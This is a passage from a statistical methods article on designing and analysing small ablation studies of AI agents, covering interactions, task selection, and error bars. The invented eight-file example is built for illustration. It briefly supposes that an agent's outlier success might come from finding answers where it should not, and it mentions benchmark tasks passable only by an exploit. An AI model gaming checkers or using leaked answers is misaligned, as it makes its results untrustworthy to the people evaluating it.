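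If exactly 150 theorems are impossible in every cell, every success comes from the other 250, so each rate must be divided by 0.625. The interaction then grows from −11.1 to −17.8 points but almost disappears in log-odds, because adding search to an agent with feedback now raises its score from 98% to 99.2%, which is a large increase in log-odds this close to 100%. Assuming a different number of impossible theorems would change these results.

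| Assumed ceiling | F × S in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.57 |
| 70% | −0.60 |
| 65% | −0.49 |
| 62.5% | −0.02 |

The interaction disappears only with a ceiling just above the best observed score, but estimates near a ceiling are very imprecise. With a ceiling of 65%, the margin is about ±1.3, so the data would be compatible with no interaction there too.

The three models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 60.5% and 65.5% with all three tools. A shared ceiling would produce scores this close together, but it would have to be at least 65.5%, not 62.5%. In a pilot on 12 of the problems, a system called Aristotle translated 11 faithfully and the agent translated 8. This suggests that some of the agent's failures were avoidable, though 12 problems is a very small sample.

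The separate counts for the two judges are more informative. A translation counted as faithful only if both accepted it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the more lenient judge. These rates use its verdict alone and are averaged over translators.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 25.25% | 41.75% |
| With feedback | 73.25% | 72.75% |

The agents with feedback now score far above 62.5%, so the stricter standard caused part of the limit. Yet search still adds nothing to their scores, and the interaction has grown to −17 points, or −0.79 in log-odds. A ceiling could explain this only if it rose when the judge became more lenient. The plateau also varies by subject. With feedback, the agent reaches about 81% in complex analysis and 52.5% in real analysis, and search hardly changes either figure. A single ceiling for all 400 theorems therefore looks unlikely, but each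 subject could still have its own, set by how much of it Lean's library covers.

The two explanations predict different results on theorems of middling difficulty. A researcher could run the agent with feedback several times on every theorem, pick the theorems it translates faithfully about half the time, and then run it again on those with and without search. If impossible theorems were hiding the benefit of search, search should add about 0.6 in log-odds on this subset, raising the agent's success rate from 50% to about 65%. If the compiler already supplies what search would find, the gain should be near zero. Lean experts could also translate the theorems that every agent failed and submit their versions to the same judges. Rejections would suggest that the judges are the problem, while acceptances would show that the theorems can be translated.

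### Tasks that every cell passes or fails

If the agent always fails a task in every cell, or always solves it, the task has an interaction of zero percentage points and provides no information about how the tools combine. Suppose that four of 12 tasks are impossible, four are trivial and four have an interaction of 30 points. The average interaction is then 10 points, which is correct for someone who will face the same mix of tasks but is only a third of the interaction on the four tasks where the settings matter.

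Mixed difficulty also distorts log-odds, even when no task is impossible. Suppose a tool adds exactly 1 to the log-odds on two tasks with success rates of 10% and 90%. The rates rise to 23% and 96%, and their average rises from 50% to 60%. The log-odds of the average rise by only 0.39. Statistical models that give each task its own difficulty avoid this problem.

Tasks that score zero in only some cells can still be informative. If an agent always fails unless it has both the hint and code, and then succeeds 60% of the time, the task is excellent evidence that the two are complementary, even though its log-odds gain is infinite. A researcher who drops every task the agent fails with neither will lose such cases.

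Some zero scores come from defects in the task. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 command-line tasks that every tested agent failed. In 78 of them, the reference solution worked and there was no sign of a software fault or a shortcut past the checker. Another 14 had a broken reference solution, eight had infrastructure problems, four could be passed only by an exploit, and the remaining 21 had not been shown to be solvable. It is therefore worth checking a task that every agent fails before treating it as evidence of a limit on the agents.

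### Choosing tasks of middling difficulty

Tasks in the middle range are the most informative about an interaction, but selecting them by their results in the study can create the effect the study is meant to measure. Suppose a 2 × 2 design crosses two tools, and the agent's true success rate is 50% on every task in all four cells. The researcher runs the bare agent five times per task and keeps the tasks it solved at most twice. By chance, it will meet that criterion on about half the tasks, with an average score of 31% on those tasks. The other three cells still average 50% on them. Each tool therefore seems to add 19 points, and the interaction is 50 − 50 − 50 + 31, or −19 points, which makes the tools look like substitutes for each other even though neither has any effect.

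*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) selects tasks in a related way for a different purpose. It tests whether planning lets a web agent do things it otherwise can't, so its "hard" tasks are the 158 of 381 that the agent failed in all 25 attempts without planning. A task with a 5% success rate has a 28% chance of producing 25 failures in a row, so some of these tasks aren't beyond the baseline agent. Fresh baseline runs would show how many. Planning also can't lower a score of zero, so these tasks can reveal benefits but not harm.

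One safe approach is to select tasks without using agents' results. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) derives part of a task's difficulty from its structure, for example how many tool calls the correct solution needs and whether they change data or only read it. For the shop files, a researcher could vary the number of rows and the share of ambiguous dates. The fourteen main selection strategies in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) also don't use agents' results, although their goal is to estimate success rates from fewer tasks.

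Another option is to use results from agents outside the study. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) keeps tasks that between 30% and 70% of its training agents pass, and evaluates the selection on held-out agents. This requires enough tasks in that range, and SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four. A task that half of all agents pass may also be trivial for the strong ones and impossible for the weak ones, so it may not be moderately difficult for the model in the study.

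A pilot with the study's own agent matches the tasks to that agent more closely. The researcher should run every cell, select tasks by their average success rate over all cells so that no cell is favored, and then discard the pilot runs. The selection range should be 20–80%, because the 30–70% band would exclude tasks that show clear interactions. A task that the agent solves only with both settings on averages 25% over four cells, and one that it fails only with both off averages 75%.

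### Which scale to use

Someone deciding whether to pay for a tool needs probabilities. If the shop has 100 files to process, giving the date hint to the stronger model yields 33 more correct answers and giving it to the weaker model yields 15, even though the gains in log-odds are equal. Epidemiologists also use the probability scale for interactions between causes of disease. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) describes a consensus that the combined effect should be compared with the sum of the separate effects, and shows that a logistic model can miss a departure from that sum in a well-known textbook example.

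Log-odds are better for comparing an effect across tasks of very different difficulty or models of very different ability. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, separates "mechanical" interactions, which arise only because probabilities stop at 0 and 1, from "conceptual" ones, where one factor really changes the influence of the other. His example is a school that texts parents when a child misses homework. If the question is how many more pupils will get an A, it matters that good pupils' grades have little room to rise, so probabilities are the right scale. If grades are only a proxy for pupils' involvement, a good pupil may become more involved without any change in grade, so Simonsohn would use the logistic coefficient.

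That coefficient isolates the conceptual interaction only if log-odds are the right scale for the process, and for agents they may not be. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, each with the same probability. In the example with the note about dates, the weaker model's rise from 5% to 20% means its failure rate per step falls from 26% to 15%. The stronger model's falls from 6.7% to 1.9%. The note removes 43% of the weaker model's errors per step and 72% of the stronger model's, so the interaction that was absent in log-odds reappears in the per-step error rates. Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single proper scale exists, and suggest checking whether the pattern holds on several plausible ones.

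Whichever scale a study uses, it should report the success rate and number of runs in every cell. Zhang and colleagues reported both, along with the counts for each judge, so readers can recalculate their interaction in log-odds and test different ceilings, which they could not do from the figure of −11.1 points alone.

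## How precise a study with few tasks can be

In the 480-run plan, each main effect compares 240 runs with 240, but all the runs come from the same 12 shop files. How much that matters depends on the question. A researcher may only want to know how the agent handles these 12 files, perhaps because they are the shop's actual backlog, and repeated runs can show this. More often the files represent a wider class, such as all order files with ambiguous dates. In that case, even exact success rates on the 12 files leave doubt about how the agent would handle the others.

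### Variation between runs and between tasks

Suppose a study has n tasks with r repeats each, and the agent's true success probability on task i is pᵢ. The success rate that the researcher observes on the task differs from pᵢ by chance, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/r. The tasks also differ from one another. Write τ² for the variance of pᵢ across the wider class, and w for the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the researcher draws tasks at random from the class, the observed rates vary for both reasons, and the variances add up to τ² + w/r. The mean score averages n of these rates, so

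variance of the mean score = (τ² + w/r) / n

More repeats shrink only w/r, while more tasks shrink the whole expression.

For example, suppose the agent's success probability is 0.9 on a third of all shop files, 0.5 on another third and 0.1 on the rest. Then τ² is 0.107 and w is 0.143. With 12 files and five repeats of each, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 10.6 percentage points. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 9.4 points, but 24 files with five repeats each would lower it to 7.5. If only the 12 files are of interest, the τ² term drops out and the standard error is 4.9 points.

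In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the same formula and simulate what happens when a researcher ignores it. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 20 attempts at each. The mean score was 48%, with a standard error of 0.073. Pooling the 400 attempts as if each were a separate task gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third as large. Noise between attempts alone gave a standard error of 0.020, which is the right figure for someone interested only in those 20 tasks, so the pooled figure is wrong whether or not the researcher wants to generalize to other tasks.

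It would be right for 400 different tasks with one attempt each. The formula gives these standard errors for other ways of dividing 400 runs among tasks like the simulated ones.

| Tasks | Repeats | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 8 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 |

(The first row differs from the 7.3 points in the simulation because Milletarì and Kundu estimated theirs from a single random sample.)

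Real agents' success rates can vary even more from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If the tasks with mixed results have success probabilities of about 0.5, then τ² is 0.167 and w is 0.083. With the six runs per task that METR normally uses, noise between runs makes up only 8% of the variance of a mean score, so further repeats would add almost no precision.

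### Which tasks are in the set

METR estimates time horizons from 228 tasks, but a few of them can change a result substantially. METR (2026) recalculated its estimates without the 34 public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from five research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply illustrates how much a small number of tasks can matter.

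Long tasks have the most influence on the horizon of a strong model, and they are scarce. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Opus 4.6 succeeds 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. The model also succeeds on 94% of tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, so those 82 tasks add almost no information about where its success rate falls to 50%. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured how long people take on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest. It now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

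The variance formula assumes that tasks are independent draws, and related tasks break that assumption. If the 12 files come from three shops with four files each, an agent that misreads one shop's layout may fail on all four. If the correlation between success rates within a shop is 0.3, the variance is 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large, and the 12 files give about as much information as six independent ones. METR's tasks fall into about 80 families, so METR calculates its intervals by resampling whole families, then tasks within them, then attempts.

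Relatedness between tasks doesn't always reduce precision this much. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 game-development tasks built on 11 shared game worlds and reports almost no correlation between success rates within a world. Treating worlds instead of tasks as the independent units raised the standard errors by only 6% on average. Neither calculation helps if the tasks don't represent the class, for instance if all 12 files are unusually short.

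### Effects vary between tasks too

An ablation study needs the precision of a difference between cells. When every task runs in every cell, the researcher can calculate one contrast per task, such as the success rate with code minus the rate without it, and average the contrasts. This removes differences in task difficulty but not the variation in the effect itself, because code may help a lot on one file and not at all on another:

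variance of the mean effect = (s² + v) / n

Here s² is the variance of the true effect between tasks, and v is the chance variance of one task's contrast. For a difference between two cells, v is 2w/r.

Turkel and colleagues show how much this pairing improves precision. They ran 13 models on their 84 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, and calculated the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the study has an 80% chance of finding significant at the 5% level. It was 9.2 points for the median pair of models and ranged from 6.2 to 11.7 across pairs. Without pairing, it would have been 18.3 points. Standard errors fall with the square root of the number of tasks, so matching this improvement without pairing would have taken about four times as many tasks.

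Still, 9.2 points is a large difference for a study with 1,344 attempts per model. The five highest-scoring models were within 1.1 points of one another, so the benchmark can't rank them.

These figures also give a rough idea of s. A minimum detectable effect of 9.2 points corresponds to a standard error of about 3.3 points, and so to a standard deviation of about 30 points between the contrasts of single tasks. Noise in 16 attempts per model can contribute a standard deviation of at most 18 points. Subtracting the variances shows that the true difference between two models must vary from task to task with a standard deviation of at least 24 points. The effects of a hint or a tool may vary more or less than differences between models do.

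Pairing helps less in METR's case, where the error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller" than those for single models (METR, 2026). But a paired test can detect a difference even when the separate intervals overlap. When METR moved to new evaluation software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes on the old software and 78 on the new, and the intervals overlapped almost entirely. A paired test on the same tasks showed that o3 scored significantly higher with the old software.

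### The 480-run plan

The plan has 12 files, eight cells and five repeats. Assume that the agent succeeds half the time in every cell and that each effect varies between files with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so s² = 0.04. The agent's success rate on one file in one cell then has a variance from chance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.05.

In a main effect, each of the eight cells has a weight of ¼ or −¼. With a chance variance of 0.05 per cell, the chance variance of the contrast is 8 × (¼)² × 0.05 = 0.025. The weights are ±½ in a two-way interaction, which raises the variance to 0.10, and ±1 in a three-way interaction, which raises it to 0.40.

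For the guidance × tools interaction, the variance is (0.04 + 0.10)/12 = 0.0117, and the standard error is 0.108. The researcher has to estimate the spread from only 12 contrasts, so a 95% interval extends 2.20 standard errors each way, from the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96. The half-width is 2.20 × 0.108, or about 24 percentage points. The table gives the other results in the same units.

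| Effect | Half-width for these 12 files | Half-width for all such files | Minimum detectable effect for all such files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | ±9 | ±16 | 23 |
| Two-way interaction | ±18 | ±24 | 33 |
| Three-way interaction | ±36 | ±42 | 59 |

The 30-point interaction in the invented shop table is about as large as a researcher could hope for. With this plan, an interaction of that size would be statistically significant only about 70% of the time. An estimate of 30 points would have an interval from 6 to 54, which establishes the sign but leaves the size very uncertain. The plan has almost no chance of detecting the three-way interaction unless the two models behave in radically different ways.

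More data can help, but it matters where the researcher adds it.

| Tasks | Repeats | Total runs | Half-width for a two-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 480 | ±24 |
| 12 | 10 | 960 | ±19 |
| 24 | 5 | 960 | ±16 |
| 60 | 1 | 480 | ±19 |
| 12 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±13 |

Doubling the number of tasks improves precision more than doubling the repeats. Running 60 files once each gives the same precision as running 12 files ten times each, with half as many runs. With 12 files, the half-width stays above about 13 points however many repeats are run. This limit is the same for main effects and interactions because the assumed spread between files is the same for both.

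The results depend on the assumed success rate and on how much the interaction is assumed to vary between files. A success rate of 50% gives the most noise between runs, so if success probabilities were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two-way half-width would fall from 24 points to about 21. If the interaction varied between files with a standard deviation of 30 points instead of 20, the half-width would rise to about 28. A researcher can't be sure of either figure in advance, but can make a rough estimate from a pilot or an earlier study.

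### When repeats are worth buying

Sixty files are better than 12 only if the researcher can get them. Someone has to write each new file, work out the right answer and test the checker, whereas a repeat costs only computing time. For a fixed budget, the most precise design has

r = √( (C / c) × (v₁ / s²) )

where C is the cost of preparing a task, c is the cost of running it once in every cell, and v₁ is the chance variance of the contrast with a single repeat.

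In the shop study, v₁ is 0.5 for a two-way interaction. If adding a new file takes as many resources as two rounds of eight runs, the best number of repeats is √(2 × 0.5 / 0.04) = 5, as in the plan. If it takes as many as 20 rounds, the best number is about 16. A main effect is less noisy within each task, with a v₁ of 0.125, so the best number of repeats is half as large in each case.

The formula ignores another use of repeats, which is to find the particular files on which a tool hurts.

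### The factor of 16

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) shows how much harder it is to measure an interaction than a main effect. Take a balanced study of N people in which outcomes have a standard deviation of σ within each group. The main effect compares two halves of the sample and has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction combines four quarters and has a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink in proportion to √N, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

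A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect therefore has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When it finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size, because only an overestimate can reach significance.

The doubled standard error follows from the design, but the halved effect comes from Gelman's assumption that interactions are typically half the size of main effects. His 2023 follow-up, which has the same title, shows how the factor changes with that assumption. The first three rows below are his examples, and the others apply the same calculation to effects from earlier sections.

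| Effect at each level of the other factor | Main effect | Interaction, ignoring sign | Sample needed for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| Code in the shop table: 20 and 50 | 35 | 30 | 5.4 times |
| Search in the Lean study: 12.4 and 1.25 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 1.5 times |
| Feedback in the Lean study: 37.9 and 26.75 | 32.3 | 11.1 | 34 times |

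The last two rows concern the same interaction. It is large compared with the effect of search but small compared with the effect of feedback, so the factor depends on which main effect the researcher compares it with.

Gelman's factor also assumes that outcomes are independent and that effects do not vary between tasks. In the 480-run plan, variation between tasks adds the same amount to the variance of a main effect and of a two-way interaction, so the interaction's standard error is about 1.5 times the main effect's instead of twice. An interaction half the size of a main effect would then need about nine times as many tasks, if the interaction varies no more between tasks than the main effect does.

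Many researchers start from a simple effect instead. Suppose a pilot finds that the hint helps an agent without tools, and a follow-up crosses the hint with code execution to see whether the hint still helps when the agent can run code. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, analyzes this kind of design for psychology experiments. If the second factor eliminates the effect, a follow-up with as many subjects per cell as a pilot with 80% power has only a 51% chance of detecting the change. If the second factor removes 70% of the effect, the follow-up to a 100-subject pilot needs 800 subjects.

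The same calculation gives a factor of 16 if code halves the hint's effect, and a factor of 1 if code reverses it, so that the hint does as much harm with code as it does good without it. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types, according to whether the effect reverses, disappears or shrinks and how large the simple effects are, and recommends a sample size for each. A researcher planning an ablation should therefore write down the four cell means they expect, because "a medium-sized interaction" is too vague to plan with.

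### Five tasks, or one

A study with only five tasks cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold on a two-sided sign-flip test, however many repeats it runs per cell. The test calculates how likely a result at least as extreme would be if each task's interaction contrast were equally likely to have had the opposite sign. Five contrasts have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs. If all five contrasts are positive, only that combination and the all-negative one are as extreme, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625, which is the lowest value possible with five tasks.

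The table shows the smallest possible p-value for other numbers of tasks, with the two-way half-width under the assumptions of the 480-run plan.

| Tasks | Smallest two-sided p | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | ±93 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | ±46 |
| 6 | 0.031 | ±39 |
| 8 | 0.008 | ±31 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | ±24 |

Six tasks are enough in principle, but only if all six contrasts have the same sign. If even the smallest has the opposite sign, p rises to at least 0.0625. Tasks with a contrast of exactly zero don't count, since flipping their sign changes nothing, so a set of eight tasks, two of which every cell fails, has the same limit as a set of six. A t-test can give a smaller p-value on five tasks, but it assumes the contrasts are normally distributed, and five are far too few to check that.

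A study with one task cannot measure how results vary between tasks. Suppose two agents attack the same cyber range, a simulated computer network of the kind the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking skills. One succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two success counts, gives p = 0.37, so two equally good agents could easily differ this much by chance. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, each agent would need more than 40 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the study would show only which agent is better on this network. The network might contain a service that the second agent is good at attacking, and the order could reverse on another network.

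Single tasks are better suited to showing that something can happen. One clean success shows that an agent can break into at least one network of this kind, which may be all a safety evaluator needs to know. If a tool reliably hurts performance on one task, that disproves the claim that it never does. Neither result shows how common such cases are.

### Getting by with part of a benchmark

Some recent work examines how few tasks a researcher can run and still reach the result of the full benchmark. In *Evaluating More with Less*, 100 of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified estimated one agent's full score to within 0.8 points and cut the cost from $225 to $47. The paper's selection strategy, which spreads the chosen tasks across categories, had the lowest median error on five of ten benchmarks. The SWE-bench Verified result is weak evidence on its own. The agent's full score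 was about 73%, so a random sample of 100 tasks would have a standard error of about 4 points and would come within 0.8 points of the full score roughly one time in six.

Choosing between two agents can take many more tasks. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Wei-Jung Huang (2026) replayed finished benchmark results in random order and applied a rule that could prefer one agent, decline to prefer it or leave the comparison open. Huang counted a share of the tasks as enough if it covered every group of tasks, left no more than a quarter of comparisons open and led the rule to contradict the full benchmark at most 5% of the time in either direction.

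| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to detect any lead | Share needed to detect a lead of over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 500 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | More than 95% | 35% |

The tau-bench row is based on only four agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to avoid most wrong verdicts, but only because the rule reached no verdict on 94% of comparisons. The requirement to cover every group also affects how many tasks are needed. When it was relaxed by one task per group on SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough to detect any lead.

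These shares are for predicting the result of a particular benchmark. That gets easier as the run goes on, because fewer tasks remain that could change the result. Huang makes no claim about future tasks. A researcher who runs all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite knows which agent won on those tasks in that set of runs, but still needs the standard error between tasks to judge whether the winner would also do better on other bugs.

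## Estimating effects from small samples

The margins for the 480-run plan depended on a guess about how much effects vary between files. Once the runs are finished, the researcher can see that variation directly by calculating the effect on each task before averaging.

### One contrast per task

In this invented study, an agent worked on eight shop files with and without the hint about dates, and with and without code execution. It attempted each file ten times in each of the four conditions. The table shows successes out of ten, and the last column is the interaction on each file, calculated from its four success rates.

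| File | Neither | Code | Hint | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | +10 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | −20 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | +90 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | −10 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | +30 |
| F | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | −10 |
| G | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 | −10 |
| H | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | +40 |
| All files | 31.25% | 52.5% | 42.5% | 78.75% | +15 |

The interaction is negative on four of the eight files, and file C supplies 90 of the 120 points in the total. A reader who saw only the bottom row would miss this and conclude that the hint and code are complementary. A plot with one dot per file would make the variation easy to see.

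The eight contrasts average 15 points with a standard deviation of 37.0, so the standard error of the average is 37.0/√8 = 13.1 points. A 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on each side of the average, from −16 to 46 points. The sign-flip test also gives little evidence of an interaction. Of the 256 ways to put plus and minus signs on these contrasts, 96 give an average at least 15 points from zero, so p = 96/256 = 0.375.

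Leaving out one file at a time shows how much the interaction estimate depends on each file. Without file C, the estimate falls to 4.3 points (interval −17 to 26). Leaving out any other file gives an average between 11 and 20 points. The main effect of code execution is much steadier. It is 28.75 points with all eight files (interval 19 to 39) and 25 points without file C (interval 19 to 31). The effect is positive on every file, so the sign-flip test gives p = 2/256 = 0.008.

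File C should still be kept, because its result is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent succeeded in all ten runs with both the hint and code, and in only one of the 30 other runs. The other seven contrasts could easily be noise around a small common value. Their standard deviation is 23 points, and chance alone would produce about 26 with ten runs per cell. The researcher should report the average with and without file C and read that file's transcripts. Almost every date in the file may be ambiguous, in which case testing a few new files of that kind would show whether the interaction is typical of them. The agent may instead have found the answer somewhere it shouldn't have been.

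Milletarì and Kundu plot real results this way. They compared a base version of Qwen-3.8-27b with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, on 104 banking-support tasks. The trained version's average success rate was 14.5 points higher, but its observed rate was lower on 28 tasks. Some of those losses are probably noise, since only 46 of the 97 increases and decreases had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

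### Resampling tasks

The t interval assumes that the contrasts roughly follow a bell curve, and those in the invented table don't. The cluster bootstrap avoids that assumption. It picks eight files at random from the eight in the study, allowing repeats, so a file can appear more than once or not at all. It includes all of a file's runs each time that file is picked. It then calculates the average interaction, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses this method with 5,000 repetitions and 90% intervals.

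For the invented table, the bootstrap interval runs from −6 to 41. It is 48 points wide, compared with 62 for the t interval, mostly because it understates the uncertainty. Eight numbers vary less around their own average than around the true average, and the bootstrap does not correct for this. Unlike the t interval, it also does not account for uncertainty in the estimated spread. When the contrasts follow a bell curve, these two faults make the interval about 22% too narrow with eight tasks and 37% too narrow with five.

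The bootstrap also draws only from the files in the sample. File C is missing from 34% of the resamples and appears at least twice in 26%, so the result depends largely on how often that file is drawn. If the researcher had happened not to include file C, the resamples would have given no sign that such files exist.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how often 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true score when many problems came from a few sources. The sources were templates for 100 maths problems and code repositories for 40 software tasks.

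| Maths templates | Intervals containing the true score | Software repositories | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 8 | 91% |
| 20 | 93% | 4 | 82% |
| 10 | 85% | 2 | 53% |
| | | 1 | 0% |

With a single repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. The shortfall for software is also partly due to Qiu giving each eligible repository an equal chance of selection, which lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. The maths results have almost no such bias, but they also get worse as the number of sources falls.

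Qiu's remedy is to estimate the variation between sources from other data, such as earlier results from other agents on the same benchmark. Widening the ordinary interval to account for this variation brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. A researcher with five tasks could similarly take the spread of an effect from a larger published study of a similar tool, if one exists. The remedy worked less well when Qiu scored success within 16 attempts instead of one, with coverage of only 76% for ten templates.

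The uncertainty a bootstrap reports depends on what is resampled as well as on the number of tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling only the runs greatly understates uncertainty. In the invented table, doing so gives a standard error of 8.75 points and an interval from about −2 to 32, which is appropriate only if the conclusions are limited to these eight files. The paper proposes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples tasks and then runs within each task. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as more conservative than the cluster bootstrap. The observed contrasts already contain the noise between runs, and the second round of resampling adds it again, which here raises the standard error to 15.0 points. With few tasks, the cluster bootstrap understates uncertainty,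 and the extra width offsets some of that, but not necessarily by the right amount.

Bootstrap p-values need similar care. Since code helps on all eight files, it also helps on average in every resample, so software may report p = 0. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* marks such p-values with an asterisk to show that none of its 5,000 draws crossed zero and that the true probability may be higher. The sign-flip test's p-value of 0.008 reflects the evidence more fairly.

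### Cluster-robust errors and the wild bootstrap

Cluster-robust standard errors are another way to allow for repeated runs. A regression program fits one equation to all 320 runs, then adds up the prediction errors within each task before squaring them, so that ten runs of one task don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Qiu notes that these standard errors are too small when there are few clusters (here, tasks), and names two partial fixes.

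A correction known as CR2 enlarges the standard errors to make up for the small number of clusters. For the invented table, the uncorrected standard error is 12.2 points, the same as the bootstrap's. CR2 raises it to 13.1 and, with the matching t distribution, reproduces the interval from −16 to 46. This will happen in any study where every task has the same number of runs in every cell. CR2 is worth the extra work when runs are missing or when the researcher wants to adjust for a variable such as file length.

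The other fix, the wild bootstrap, keeps every task in the sample. It assumes no interaction, randomly flips the sign of each task's deviation from that assumption, and recalculates the t statistic. With only one contrast per task, this is the same as the sign-flip test, and p is again 0.375. Both tests require the contrasts to be symmetric around zero when there is no interaction.

### Error bars for small evaluations

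Much of the debate about error bars in AI evaluation concerns single success rates and comparisons between two models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger unseen population. It gives formulas for the standard error of a score and of the difference between two models, with clustered errors where several questions share a source. The formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

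In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested confidence intervals from the central limit theorem (CLT) and from the bootstrap on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Both kinds of interval contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The problem is clearest when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. After no successes in ten runs, the usual CLT formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for success rates, gives a much more realistic 0% to 28%.

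Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions, and models compared on the same questions. Miller's clustered standard errors were too small when there was little data, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulations drew the true values from the method's own prior distributions. When the researchers changed the simulations so that models mostly did well or mostly did badly, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the standard intervals. But the main comparison leaves out the t distribution and corrections such as CR2, so it doesn't show that a Bayesian model is the only option for a small ablation.

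Wilson intervals work well for the success rate in a single cell on a single task, where the runs are independent repeats. They are wrong for the averages in the bottom row of the invented table, each taken over 80 runs, and they don't apply to interactions.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a program that chooses a statistical method according to the size and type of the data. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and the program prints no statistics with fewer than 15. The 15-item cut-off is based loosely on simulations in which false positives were hardest to control at about that size. By that rule, neither the eight files here nor the 12 in the 480-run plan would get an interval. That seems too strict for a planned experiment with many runs per task, since readers can at least see from an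 interval of −16 to 46 that they shouldn't trust the estimate of 15. The rule is reasonable for a program that can't check how its users collected their data.

### A logistic model with terms for each task

A mixed-effects logistic model analyses all the runs together in log-odds, while allowing tasks to differ. For a 2 × 2 study, the success probability pᵢ on task i is given by

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = (b₀ + u₀ᵢ) + (b₁ + u₁ᵢ)A + (b₂ + u₂ᵢ)B + (b₃ + u₃ᵢ)AB

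where A stands for code and B for the hint, each coded −½ for off and +½ for on. The b terms are averages over tasks, so b₃ is the average interaction in log-odds. The u terms are the ways in which task i departs from those averages, and the model assumes that each kind of departure follows a bell curve centred on zero. The random intercept, u₀ᵢ, makes some tasks easier than others. The other three are random slopes, which let the effects of code, of the hint and of their combination differ from task to task.

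Many analyses include an intercept for each file but no slopes. They assume that code has the same effect in log-odds on every file, so each extra run seems to add new evidence about the effect on files in general. For the invented table, a simplified version of this model in percentage points gives a standard error of 9.3 points instead of 13.1, and an interval from −3 to 33. If the researcher had made 100 runs per cell and found the same success rates, the interval would be 9 to 21, which would look like a clear interaction. The t interval on the eight contrasts would still run from −16 to 46, because there would still be only eight files, one of them very unlike the rest.

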